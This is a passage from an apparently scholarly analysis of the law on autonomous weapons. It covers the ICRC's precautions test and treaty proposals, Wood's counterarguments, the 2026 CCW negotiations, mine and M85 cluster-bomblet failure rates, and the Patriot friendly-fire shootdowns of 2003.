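While the United States asks whether a commander's reliance on a machine is reasonable, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) starts from the fact that the commander cannot know exactly what the weapon will strike, where or when. In its position paper of October 2025, reissued that December with an executive summary, the ICRC works out what a user must therefore settle before activating the weapon. It then derives the limits that it wants states to write into a treaty.

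### When an attack begins

Most of the duties in Article 57 apply only to attacks, so their scope depends on what counts as an attack. A soldier firing a rifle decides to use force and uses it at almost the same moment. With an autonomous weapon, hours can pass between the decision and the strike. This gap has led lawyers to disagree about whether a weapon that strikes five times is carrying out one attack or five, and whether an attack begins when someone activates the weapon or when something triggers it.

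The ICRC argues that each time the weapon selects and engages a target, it constitutes a separate attack, and that every one of these attacks begins at activation. People have to judge whether an attack is lawful, and with these weapons they can do so only before activation, since nobody intervenes afterwards. The ICRC also cites the law on mines. Under a 1996 protocol, several rules that normally govern attacks apply from the moment soldiers lay a mine, even if it does not explode for months.

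These reasons show that precautions must be taken early, but not quite that the attack itself begins early, because Article 57 already binds people who are still planning an attack. The United States also requires early precautions, although it distinguishes activating a weapon from attacking with it.

The two views differ about the hours between activation and the first shot. If an attack is under way from activation, the crew of a ship's defensive gun that sees an airliner approaching has a specific duty to suspend it. On the American view there is no attack to suspend yet, so the crew has only the general duty of constant care. A careful crew would switch off the gun either way. The ICRC's answer also has an odd consequence. A gun that stays on all night without firing has carried out no attack, so nobody can tell at activation whether one has begun. In practice, though, the ICRC's answer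 prevents users from claiming that their duties had not started yet. Sari raises a different objection to it, that users cannot finish verifying a target at activation.

### What the user must settle before activation

If users can assess strikes only when they activate the weapon, they have to assess all of them then. The ICRC therefore requires users to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with IHL, whoever or whatever triggers them, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. Users must also allow for relevant, reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and a strike.

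A strike on an object is lawful only if the object makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. The user of an autonomous weapon has to judge this before the weapon selects the object. That is easiest for objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, fighter jets, warships and military radars, because their role changes little. Other objects become military objectives only because of where they are, what the enemy is using them for or what it intends to use them for. The ICRC gives the examples of a hill, a hotel temporarily housing troops and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. A bus taking soldiers to the front is a lawful target on that trip, but it may be back on its usual route by the time the weapon finds it. Such changes in use are hard to put into a target profile, and the enemy's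 intentions are even harder.

Autonomous weapons are hardest to use lawfully against people. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much the same to a sensor as one about to raise it to fire, and a wounded soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations. Swarms of these weapons might keep striking wounded soldiers until nobody was left, which could breach the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

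Planners must also weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage for each possible strike. This harm includes foreseeable indirect effects, such as those of damage to a city's infrastructure. If several loitering munitions attack radars as part of one operation against an air-defence system, the military advantage of each strike includes its contribution to that operation. But if a weapon simply destroys whatever launchers it finds, planners must weigh each strike separately. They cannot use the low expected harm of nine strikes in empty fields to offset the harm expected from a tenth beside a clinic.

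To make these assessments, the user has to understand how the sensors work, what the target profile contains and what effects the weapon could have in the circumstances. According to the ICRC, that includes possible errors and malfunctions, whether from the design or the surroundings, as well as tampering. It also includes how the system reacts to deception and countermeasures, and whether darkness or bad weather affects what it measures. A commander whose missile searches for launchers would need to know whether a lorry with a long load resembles a launcher on its sensor, whether a cheap decoy would attract the missile, and whether the missile could leave the search area if the enemy jams its navigation.

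The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack, and therefore unlawful, to activate a weapon without knowing whether anything other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it in that place. The same applies to activating it against troop carriers where the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. The ICRC compares launching a weapon whose effects the user cannot predict to "blind firing".

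The ICRC considers a system indiscriminate by nature if its design prevents anyone from understanding, predicting or explaining what it will do, so no preparation by the user, such as choosing the place or time of an attack, would make it lawful. It expects this to apply to weapons whose machine learning changes how they work after an attack has begun, and probably to complex swarms.

### Why technical features are not enough

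Designers can build safeguards into a weapon, such as a mechanism that deactivates it after a set time or a fuse that responds only to certain signals. The ICRC says that having these features "does not in and of itself fulfil" the user's duty to take all feasible precautions.

Its argument rests partly on the structure of Article 57. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful, so instructions issued in advance are not enough by themselves. Attackers must also keep collecting and analysing information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. A timer is much like an instruction issued in advance, because it is set without knowing what will happen later. A perfect self-destruct mechanism limits how long a weapon stays dangerous, but it does not protect a bus that arrives in the first hour.

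The ICRC also holds that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse the lack of a precaution that would have been feasible with a different weapon. On this view, an army that launches a missile with no data link cannot justify failing to call it back by saying that this was not feasible after launch. If the attacker could have used a weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike, or that leaves time to warn civilians, and this would have reduced the harm, the rules may require that weapon instead. The ICRC applies the same reasoning to a weapon that acts too fast for anyone to stop it.

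This closes a loophole, since otherwise an army could reduce its duties by buying weapons that nobody can recall. But the word "may" matters, because the alternative has to be feasible and has to spare more civilians. A crewed aircraft may not be feasible if the enemy would probably shoot it down. A chance to intervene does not guarantee less harm to civilians, since an operator with a poor video feed and ten seconds to decide may well do worse than the software. In that case the same rule can favour the autonomous weapon, as the United States argues.

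### From the reasoning to the limits

However well users know a weapon, they cannot assess every strike it might make if it roams over a province for a week, because there are too many. The ICRC concludes that users can make this assessment only if strict constraints reduce the number of possible outcomes. Each limit it proposes removes something the user would otherwise have to predict.

| Limit the ICRC proposes | What the user no longer has to predict | How a force could apply it |
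|---|---|---|
| Only targets that are military by nature | Whether the enemy will still be using a civilian object at the time of the strike | Target profile or target list |
| No civilians or civilian objects present | Who will be near a target, or look like one | Choice of place and hour, barriers |
| Limited duration | How the situation might change over days or weeks | Time setting |
| Limited area | What else the weapon might come across farther away | Search area |
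| Limited number of strikes | How often the weapon might repeat an error | Setting or ammunition load |
| Ability to supervise, intervene and deactivate, where feasible | Every change that might call for cancelling the attack | Data link and controls |

If a person cannot intervene, the weapon must have an effective device that destroys or neutralises it, and a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose.

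Some of the limits follow more closely from existing law than others. Bounds on time and area come almost directly from the duty to foresee what the weapon will do. The requirement that no civilians be present is stricter than the current rules, which do not forbid every attack near civilians. The ICRC thinks existing IHL does not answer every question, notes that states disagree about what the law already requires, and presents its treaty proposals as an addition. It also argues that the proposed limits are workable because armed forces already observe many of them. Many autonomous weapons stay in one place, operators supervise almost all of them in real time, with mines the main exception, and forces sometimes put up barriers to keep civilians away.

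The missile that searches for launchers would meet the limit on targets, because a rocket launcher is military by nature. It would meet the limit on situations only if the army knew the countryside was empty. If the missile had no data link, it would also need a self-destruct device.

### Conduct or result?

The drafters of Article 57 dropped the words "shall ensure", but the ICRC now says that users must "ensure" that every possible strike will comply with the law. If this means that no strike may turn out to be unlawful, the ICRC's position restores the standard that the drafters rejected and applies it to weapons over which the user has less control.

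Hardly any weapon could meet such a standard among civilians. If a recogniser wrongly matches each passing lorry with probability q, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match after n lorries is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For the invented recogniser that wrongly matches 1 per cent of lorries, the chance is about 10 per cent after ten lorries and 63 per cent after a hundred. A recogniser a hundred times better would still wrongly match at least one lorry in about 18 per cent of searches along a motorway with 2,000 lorries. Better engineering can lower the chance of a false match, but it reaches zero only in an area with no lorries. The ICRC therefore has good reason to put so much weight on keeping these weapons away from civilians, because only in areas without civilians could a user come close to guaranteeing the result.

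The ICRC's qualifications support a milder reading. Users must account only for changes that are reasonably foreseeable. They must be able to predict the weapon's effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty" and be "reasonably satisfied" that the attack will not be indiscriminate. These qualifications would be pointless if only the outcome counted. On this reading, "any and all possible strikes" describes how widely the user has to look. The commander considers the kinds of object that could trigger the missile, such as launchers, mobile cranes and lorries with long loads, and deals with each by changing the area, the hour or the target list, or by not launching. If the missile then hits a lorry that nobody could have expected on a closed military road, the commander has not breached the duty under this reading.

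That is still a duty of conduct, though stricter than the American one. A user who can foresee a particular kind of unlawful strike has to prevent it, however well the weapon performs otherwise, whereas the American test gives considerable weight to good average performance.

It remains unclear how to treat errors that are foreseeable but rare. Every army knows that some of its soldiers will mistake a farmer for a fighter, but nobody concludes that every patrol is an indiscriminate attack. A launch with a 63 per cent chance of a false match is surely unlawful, while few people would object to a chance of one in a million. The ICRC does not say where the line falls between them, and the United States does not put a figure on "sufficient reliability" either.

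### Wood on unpredictability and foreseeable mistakes

Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that unpredictability does not make autonomous weapons unlawful as a class. Nathan Wood, who leads a research group on military ethics at Hamburg University of Technology, starts from the point that a rifle cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, and that the legal duty to distinguish between them binds the people who use the weapon. Every weapon has limitations, so the question is whether it is predictable enough for a particular mission. Users can make a weapon more predictable through its settings and ordnance, and one that remains less predictable will have fewer lawful uses.

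The two sides agree on this more than they seem to. The ICRC also distinguishes between a weapon that is indiscriminate everywhere and an indiscriminate use of an acceptable one, and Wood also expects users to know what a weapon does badly and in which situations. Wood cites the rule from the Hostages trial after the Second World War, which judges commanders' decisions by the information reasonably available to them at the time. The rule does not protect a commander who ignores a known error rate, because that rate is available information.

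The ICRC and Wood do disagree about software that keeps changing after activation and about complex swarms. One of the ICRC's reasons is that users could predict a swarm's behaviour only as a set of probabilities. That is a weak reason on its own. Gunners can predict where their shells will land only as a spread around the aim point, and they can use artillery lawfully because they know how wide the spread is. But the ICRC's reasoning also contains a good reply to Wood. A weapon can be predictable enough for a mission only if somebody can find out how predictable it is. Gunners know the spread from many earlier shells of the same kind. If software alters itself after launch, the tests describe an earlier version, and the user no longer knows how wide the spread is.

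Wood argues, more provocatively, that an attack can be lawful even if the user expects the weapon to target some civilians by mistake. In Wood's example, an enemy command centre stands in a city, with five to ten civilians such as cleaners and secretaries inside and an office building next door. The target is important enough that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can either drop a guided bomb, which will kill everyone in the building and may endanger people next door, or send in a small autonomous drone with a gun. The drone is highly reliable at recognising uniforms but only moderately reliable at recognising weapons, so it will sometimes mistake a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The attacker expects it to kill all the soldiers and three to five civilians.

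Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too. The attacker aims both at the same military objective, knowing that civilians will die, and the drone kills fewer of them. Since attackers must minimise civilian harm, choosing the bomb would be illegal. Wood considers the objection that the bomb kills civilians incidentally while the drone singles them out, and replies that the drone carries out a process and is not an agent. The only attacker is the person who sends it, and that person's target is the command centre.

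How the ICRC can reply depends on what it counts as one attack. Wood sees a single attack on the building, while the ICRC counts each engagement of a specific person as an attack. On the ICRC's view, shooting a cleaner is therefore an attack on a civilian, which no military advantage can justify. The ICRC would in any case ban the drone by treaty because it targets people.

In this example the ICRC's position is hard to accept, because following it could mean dropping the bomb and killing more civilians. A commander would first have to look for a third option, such as a raid by soldiers. But the example is about as favourable to Wood as it could be, because the building is a known military objective and a lawful attack already puts everyone inside it at risk. Wood extends the argument to open country, where an anti-tank weapon might confuse heavy construction vehicles with tanks. Wood thinks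 using it there could still be lawful if destroying the tanks is critical, no more discriminate weapon is available and the risk to civilians does not outweigh the gain. This is much less convincing. A digger driver miles from the nearest tank is not beside any target, and is in danger only because the weapon may mistake the digger for a tank. Calling the driver's death incidental would treat the whole region as the objective and leave little of the duty to verify targets.

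### What states accepted in 2026

Governments negotiate over these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026 the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the convention's expert group, which had to agree on elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding.

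The group worked from a running draft. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is provisional, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". It still restricted the weapons to targets that are military by nature, but it no longer contained other parts of the ICRC's test. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that participants in an online meeting in January complained that earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing.

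#### The July draft

On 7 July the chair circulated a draft of the group's final report in which predictability and reliability were back. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from August, describes its main provisions:

- Paragraph 32 prohibited using these weapons where their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited as required by IHL".
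- Paragraph 36 required human judgement and control and listed specific measures for putting them into practice.
- Paragraphs 38 and 39 required testing, including in "realistic and variable operational environments", and functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets that are "adequately predictable and reliable".
- Paragraph 39(c) also required traceability and explainability, which concern whether people can reconstruct and account for what a system did.

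A text like this would have helped a commander. Paragraph 32 comes close to the ICRC's rule on what the user must foresee, and the testing provisions would have given the commander a basis for foreseeing it.

Since December, the draft had lost its limit to targets that are military by nature, and it did not ban weapons that target people. The ICRC proposed adding both such a ban and the limit, which it worded as "That the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature" (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems). It still called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty and asked states to preserve it.

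#### The September session

The expert group began its last session on 31 August, and on 3 September the chair presented a revised draft. According to the automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained a small change to paragraph 39. The text would now ensure only that a system "can be understood", because "an understanding is difficult to ensure".

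The change is larger than it looks, because the ICRC requires the user to understand the weapon, and a system that can be understood may be clear to its engineers but not to the officer who launches it. The chair still had a point, since no rule about design can make an officer learn how the weapon works. A complete text would have needed one requirement for developers and another for users.

Some delegations objected that terms such as "predictable" had no agreed meaning in IHL, and the chair added clarifications to win them over. In another United Nations transcript from the session, a delegate proposes a qualifier such as "adequately", arguing that a system needs to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. This was a sensible compromise, since no weapon can be completely predictable in war. The same delegate asked the group to restore the word "realistic" to a paragraph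 on testing. Canada, France and South Korea were ready to accept the chair's text unchanged. Switzerland called it a minimum basis and warned that further deletions would put the whole package at risk, according to the United Nations transcript.

Even so, more deletions followed. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, as a later United Nations transcript confirms, in a session that ran past midnight. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, or to design, development and ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames states including Russia and the United States for the deletions. The group's report still characterises the weapons, restricts those that cannot comply with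 IHL and affirms that compliance requires human judgement and control.

States interpret even that affirmation differently. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. That reading is compatible with the ICRC's test, which concerns what the user settles before activation, but it is harder to reconcile with the ICRC's demand that users be able to intervene wherever feasible.

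The deletions do not make unpredictable weapons lawful, because users still have to foresee a weapon's effects well enough to comply with the rules on attacks. But the states dropped the words that would have specified what evidence developers should produce, so a commander asking for test results for a particular kind of terrain cannot cite the report to support the request.

#### The vote and the review conference

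In October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to approve draft resolution L.37, which calls on the convention's members to negotiate additional rules. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, according to Rahel Hassen of the Institute for Security Studies, writing on allAfrica.

The majority is impressive, but it is weak evidence of support for any particular limit, because a state can favour negotiations and still oppose a specific rule, such as one that no civilians may be present. By early September, Human Rights Watch had counted only 76 states that had expressed support for moving to negotiations, 70 of them members of the convention. Voting for a resolution probably commits a government to less than expressing that support does. The size of the majority also matters less than who is in the minority when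 decisions require consensus, and three of the five opponents are major military powers.

The convention's members met in Geneva for their review conference from 16 to 20 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

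Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC considered it a missed opportunity. Its director for international law, Cordula Droege, stressed afterwards that the organisation wants limits that nobody may cross, above all against machines that target people, rather than a ban on all autonomous weapons (Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* relays the remarks from the Guardian).

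Both assessments are fair. For the first time, the members have told the group to develop an instrument rather than a list of possible elements. But the instrument may be voluntary, and the states could not agree to mention, among other things, predictability, which matters most to a commander who has to decide in advance. Until at least 2028, the ICRC's limits bind commanders only where existing law already requires them, as the mine treaties partly do.

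## Mines and submunitions: built-in safeguards with required failure rates

The mine treaties set requirements for how a weapon must perform, and one treaty gives figures. Negotiators in Geneva cut such requirements from their report in 2026. These requirements are easier to set for mines because mines are so simple. The ICRC calls mines that are set off by their victims rudimentary autonomous weapons. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by congressional auditors on American land mines in the 1991 Gulf War, lists plain pressure fuzes as well as anti-tank fuzes that respond to sound, magnetism, infrared light or vibration.

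The soldiers who lay mines cannot change the trigger, but they choose where to put the mines, how many to lay and, with some models, how long the mines stay active. Most American self-destructing mines have a fixed self-destruct device with a timer that can be set to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. Because the trigger does little to distinguish a tank from a bus, most of the protection for civilians has to come from where the mines are laid and for how long.

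### From 1907 to 1996

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 dealt with sea mines that explode on contact. In the text that the U.S. Department of State publishes, a drifting mine must become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must do so once it has missed its target. Each rule takes effect at about the time the weapon's user can no longer tell what it will hit.

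Users of these devices still had duties of their own. States that laid anchored mines had to take "every possible precaution" to protect peaceful shipping and do their utmost to make the mines harmless after a limited time. If they stopped watching a minefield, they had to notify shipowners of the danger zone as soon as military needs allowed.

On paper, the convention allowed no failures, but it had large gaps. States whose mines lacked the devices only had to convert them "as soon as possible", and the rules applied only if every state in the war was a party. According to the article *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the treaty has never strictly applied in any war since. It also does not cover modern influence mines, which react to a passing ship without contact, though it has influenced customary law on sea mines.

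Amended Protocol II, which states adopted in 1996 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, requires two built-in safeguards and limits how often they may fail. A self-destruction mechanism blows the mine up, and a self-deactivation feature disables it by exhausting a part it needs, such as a battery. Under the protocol's Technical Annex, no more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days of laying. With both safeguards, no more than one activated mine in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days.

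Suppose an army lays 1,000 such mines and all of them become active. Up to 100 may still be live after 30 days, but no more than one after 120 days. If the first device leaves 100 live on day 30, the back-up has to disable 99 of them. If it leaves only 20, the back-up has to disable 19. The annex sets no limit for the three months in between, so a back-up could disable nothing until day 119 and still comply. The deactivated mines remain in the ground with their explosive, and a farmer cannot tell them from any that are still live.

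Earl Howe of the British defence ministry misstated the requirement to the House of Lords a few days after the negotiations, saying that the 99.9 per cent figure applied to the mines that fail to self-destruct (Hansard, 1996). That would allow one live mine in 10,000, a limit ten times stricter than the annex's one in 1,000 of all activated mines. Because the annex counts only activated mines, it excludes any that never armed themselves.

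#### Which mines need a fence

The figures apply only to anti-personnel mines. Those delivered by artillery, rocket or aircraft always need both devices. Hand-laid ones need them unless the army marks the perimeter of the mined area, keeps civilians out with a fence or other means, has soldiers monitor the area, and clears the mines before abandoning it. Remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines need the devices only "to the extent feasible", with no maximum failure rate, and hand-laid anti-vehicle mines do not need them at all. The annex let states delay compliance for their older anti-personnel mines by up to nine years.

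An army whose mines have both devices still has to take all feasible precautions. For any mine, the protocol's list of things to consider includes the minefield's effect on local civilians for as long as it exists, and measures such as fencing, signs, warnings and monitoring. In 1997, most states decided that these rules were not enough and banned anti-personnel mines, so the figures now matter mainly to armies outside that ban.

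American mines were supposed to fail far less often than the protocol allows. The Pentagon claimed that 99.99 per cent of them self-destructed, based on proving-ground tests of nearly 67,000 mines. US forces used about 118,000 in the Gulf War, so about 12 should have failed. According to *Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq*, by the American watchdog group POGO, the contractor that cleared one of seven sectors in Kuwait reported 1,977 failed mines there.

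The Department of Defense replied that the contractor had misidentified ordnance. The contractor had reported 746 duds of one type of anti-tank mine, although US forces had fired only 432 of them. Nobody should calculate a failure rate from data with such a bad error. But even without those 746, the contractor had reported more than 1,200 duds, about a hundred times what the Pentagon's figure implied for the whole war. GAO reports that some American commanders were reluctant to use mines where their own troops might have to pass, partly because more mines and submunitions were failing than expected.

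### The M85: claims and counts

There is better evidence for the M85, a 292-gram bomblet developed by Israel Military Industries. One artillery shell scatters 49 of them. The M85 explodes on impact and does not select targets, so it is not an autonomous weapon. But a dud, a bomblet that fails to explode on impact, can still explode when somebody disturbs it, much like a mine. The manufacturer therefore added a self-destruct mechanism, and many people came to regard the M85 as the best bomblet of its kind.

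States that stocked the M85 submunition said that fewer than 1 per cent failed. British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed a failure rate of 0.74 per cent, and the manufacturer gave a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 per cent. King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, compared such claims with Norwegian tests and with what Israeli shells had left behind in southern Lebanon in 2006. The three were a former British bomb disposal officer, a Norwegian defence scientist and a policy adviser at the mine-clearance group Norwegian People's Aid. Norway's foreign ministry paid for the study while states were negotiating a ban on cluster munitions in a process launched in Oslo, so the study had a political purpose. But it explains its counting in enough detail for a sceptical reader to repeat the calculations.

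Israel had not released its firing records, so the researchers had to estimate how many bomblets had fallen. They estimated the number of shells from empty casings, craters and the base parts that drop off just before the bomblets come out, then multiplied by 49, the number of bomblets in each shell. To count duds, a clearance team searched the surface and the top 20 centimetres of soil, and photographed and mapped each dud it found. The researchers also counted duds that the Lebanese army had already removed, if they could establish the exact positions.

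They examined six sites and calculated a failure rate for the three where the evidence was good enough. At the first, they counted 19 duds, including one that had killed a goat, from at most four shells, a failure rate of at least 9.6 per cent. The second had 17 duds from three shells (11.5 per cent), and the third had six from a single shell (12.2 per cent). Across the three sites, 42 of 392 bomblets were duds, or 10.7 per cent.

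| Figure | Basis | What it counts | Duds per 1,000 bomblets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | Manufacturer's tests | Armed duds only | 0.6 |
| 0.74% | British planning figure, Iraq 2003 | All duds | 7 |
| 0.92% | Norwegian test 2006, smaller propellant charge | All duds | 9 |
| 1.47% | Norwegian test 2006, larger charge | All duds | 15 |
| 2.3% | Test of British stock in Norway, 2005 | All duds | 23 |
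| 10.7% | Lebanon, three sites combined | Duds from shells that opened normally | 107 |
| 25% | Lebanon, all four shells at the third site | All duds | 250 |

The last two rows differ because King and colleagues left out shells that had crashed unopened or opened too close to the ground. At the third site, this removed 43 duds from three shells. The exclusion is fair for judging the bomblet, since the fault lay in the shell or its crew. But the excluded duds still matter to a commander, who fires whole shells, and to the people who live where they land.

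The choice of sites, by contrast, biases the estimate upward. The researchers worked from a list of places where somebody had already found unexploded bomblets, so, as they admit, it would have omitted any strike that left none. If 1 per cent of bomblets failed, independently of one another, about six shells in ten would leave no duds, and only about one in 100,000 would leave six or more. Failures within one shell are probably not independent, because its bomblets share the same spin and often the same production batch, so the true odds are less extreme. Still, the selection could have inflated the 10 per cent estimate somewhat, but not enough to make 1 per cent credible. At another site, the Mines Advisory Group estimated a failure rate between 1.5 and 3 per cent after a short visit, and expected a proper search to find more duds.

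### Why the tests looked so good

The M85's self-destruct mechanism relies on parts of its main fuze, so the two can fail together. When the shell opens, each bomblet comes out spinning. A ribbon unfurls and unscrews the striker, and a slide then moves the detonator into line and ignites a delay charge. If the bomblet does not explode on landing, the delay should set it off 15 seconds after ignition, usually 5 to 7 seconds after impact. But the delay ignites only if the slide moves, and it uses the same detonator as the main fuze. If one bomblet crushes another's fuze on the way out of the shell, both mechanisms fail. Even if each mechanism failed only one time in ten, nobody could assume that both would fail only one time in a hundred, because that calculation requires the failures to be independent.

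In 2006, Norwegian testers fired 9,408 M85 bomblets onto flat, hard gravel, which suits an impact fuze. They found 104 duds, or 1.11 per cent. The self-destruct mechanism was needed only 35 times, because nearly all the other bomblets had either exploded on impact or never armed. It worked 26 times. Without it, the failure rate would have been 1.38 per cent. So despite its size, the test gave little evidence of how reliable the mechanism was, apart from the statistical difficulty of proving any low failure rate. On soft ground, more bomblets would have depended on the mechanism.

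The failure rate also depended on the propellant charge, which the gun crew chooses. A larger charge makes the shell spin faster, which damages more bomblets. In the tests, the M85 met Norway's 1 per cent limit only with the smaller of two charges, although the testers reached 21 kilometres with both. Some Israeli guns can take an even larger charge, but the researchers did not know which charges Israel had used in Lebanon.

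Other explanations are less certain. The bomblets in Lebanon dated from 1990 and were six or seven years older than those in the Norwegian test. The researchers doubt that this mattered much, but they also cite a US Army specialist's warning that delay charges are notoriously sensitive to ageing. They describe the ground in Lebanon as mostly hard and lightly vegetated, but note elsewhere that olive trees caught many bomblets. The study gives stronger evidence of a gap between tests and combat than of its causes. Switzerland said that its modified M85 was different, but the researchers replied that small design changes would not affect most causes of failure.

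The manufacturer's figure of 0.06 per cent is disputed separately because it leaves out unarmed duds, as if they were safe. Norwegian scientists put 93 unarmed M85s into cement mixers to imitate rough handling and transport. They had expected none to explode, but 18 did. About half the duds in Lebanon were armed, so even without the unarmed ones, the rate there was roughly 5 per cent of the bomblets.

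### A convention without a failure rate

Some governments wanted the new treaty to exempt any bomblet with a self-destruct mechanism, or any that failed less than 1 per cent of the time, but the text that the Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) adopted in Dublin contains neither exemption. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a weapon only if it has five features, which must serve to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks from unexploded submunitions. The weapon must contain fewer than ten submunitions. Each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, be designed to detect and engage a single target object, and have both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature.

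The M85 fails on every point. The CBU-105, with its 40 munitions, fails on number alone.

An inspector can check most of these features by taking the weapon apart, whereas checking a failure rate would take thousands of firings and agreement on what ground to test on. The limit on the number of submunitions also helps when some of them fail. At a failure rate of 10 per cent, a weapon with nine submunitions leaves on average less than one dud, while a shell of M85s leaves about five. But the criteria do not specify how well a submunition must recognise its target, so one that detects a single object and hits a bus meets them as well as one that hits a tank.

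### Using a reliability figure

The British artillery fired 102,802 M85s in Iraq in 2003. At the 0.74 per cent failure rate its commanders assumed, about 760 would have remained as duds. A Norwegian bomb disposal expert who worked there remembered two to four duds per shell, which would mean between 4,000 and 8,000. That is one person's recollection, but the difference is large enough to change a decision about whether to fire into the edge of a town. Human Rights Watch, which the M85 study cites, thought British forces had used the weapon with less care because they had been promised a low failure rate.

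It would be unfair to blame those commanders, who had an official figure, for not knowing the results of tests that came two or three years later. But in 2003 they could have asked on what ground, with which charge and with ammunition of what age that figure was measured, and whether "failure" included unarmed duds and shells that did not open. They could then have judged whether 0.74 per cent applied to their own mission or only to a test range. A commander who relied on 1 per cent today would have a much weaker excuse, because the Lebanese results have been public since 2007.

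If nobody can answer, it is sensible to plan for a much higher failure rate and see whether the attack is still acceptable. With the M85, a commander could also use the smaller charge where the range allows, fire fewer shells, record where they land for the clearance teams, or choose another weapon. The number of shells matters as much as the failure rate, since even a true rate of 1 per cent would have left about a thousand duds in Iraq.

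Much of this carries over to weapons that search for targets, but a dud rate measures only how often a weapon remains dangerous after it should have become harmless. The greater worry with a searching weapon is that it will strike the wrong object without malfunctioning. Such errors are harder to count than duds, which stay where they fell. To calculate how often a missile mistakes lorries for launchers, investigators would need to know how many lorries it correctly ignored, and those lorries will have left the area. The enemy also has far more to gain from building a decoy than from tampering with a bomblet's delay charge.

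A minefield also has a boundary that soldiers can mark, fence and guard, which is why Amended Protocol II can accept a hand-laid mine with no timer. No army can fence off the 62 square miles that LOCAAS could search, and warning signs would also alert the crew of the targeted launcher. The nearest equivalent is to confine the search to roads that the army has already closed to civilians.

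## Patriot in Iraq in 2003: settings that did not fit the situation

Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles, has software that sorts everything its radar detects. The people who run it can change much of how the software does this, whereas a mine has one trigger and a few settings. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado, killing its crew, Kevin Main and Dave Rhys Williams, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

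The victims were friendly aircrew, and the duty to take precautions protects civilians, so these losses are not breaches of Article 57. They do show, in unusual detail, how an army came to trust a weapon more than it should have. Patriot misidentified the Tornado because of its flight path and silent transponder, both of which an airliner could also have.

### How Patriot sorts what it sees

Two soldiers in a truck-mounted control station ran each battery, and a battalion command post coordinated several batteries. The software classifies each radar track as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar transmissions, so they fly straight towards the battery's radar. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, Patriot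 recognises hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic challenge known as identification friend or foe (IFF). A friendly aircraft's transponder should reply automatically, but it may be broken or jammed, or the battery may lack the right code, so silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy than a correct reply is of a friend.

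According to the US Army manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, the software then ranks the hostile tracks and, depending on the mode, either fires by itself or waits for the operator's command. An operator can override the automatic mode. But John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that this mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement.

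The automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a short-lived system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, a task for which commanders would have accepted almost any risk. Patriot works lower, in more crowded airspace. When the Army fielded it in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles that arrived too fast for people to handle each step. There were reports of close calls with friendly aircraft during the war, but the Army came out of it confident in the automatic mode.

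| Part of Patriot | Kind | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Radar, missile seeker and engagement logic | Fixed | Developers, through new hardware or software |
| Criteria for classing a track as a missile | Programmable | Whoever programmed the computer before the mission |
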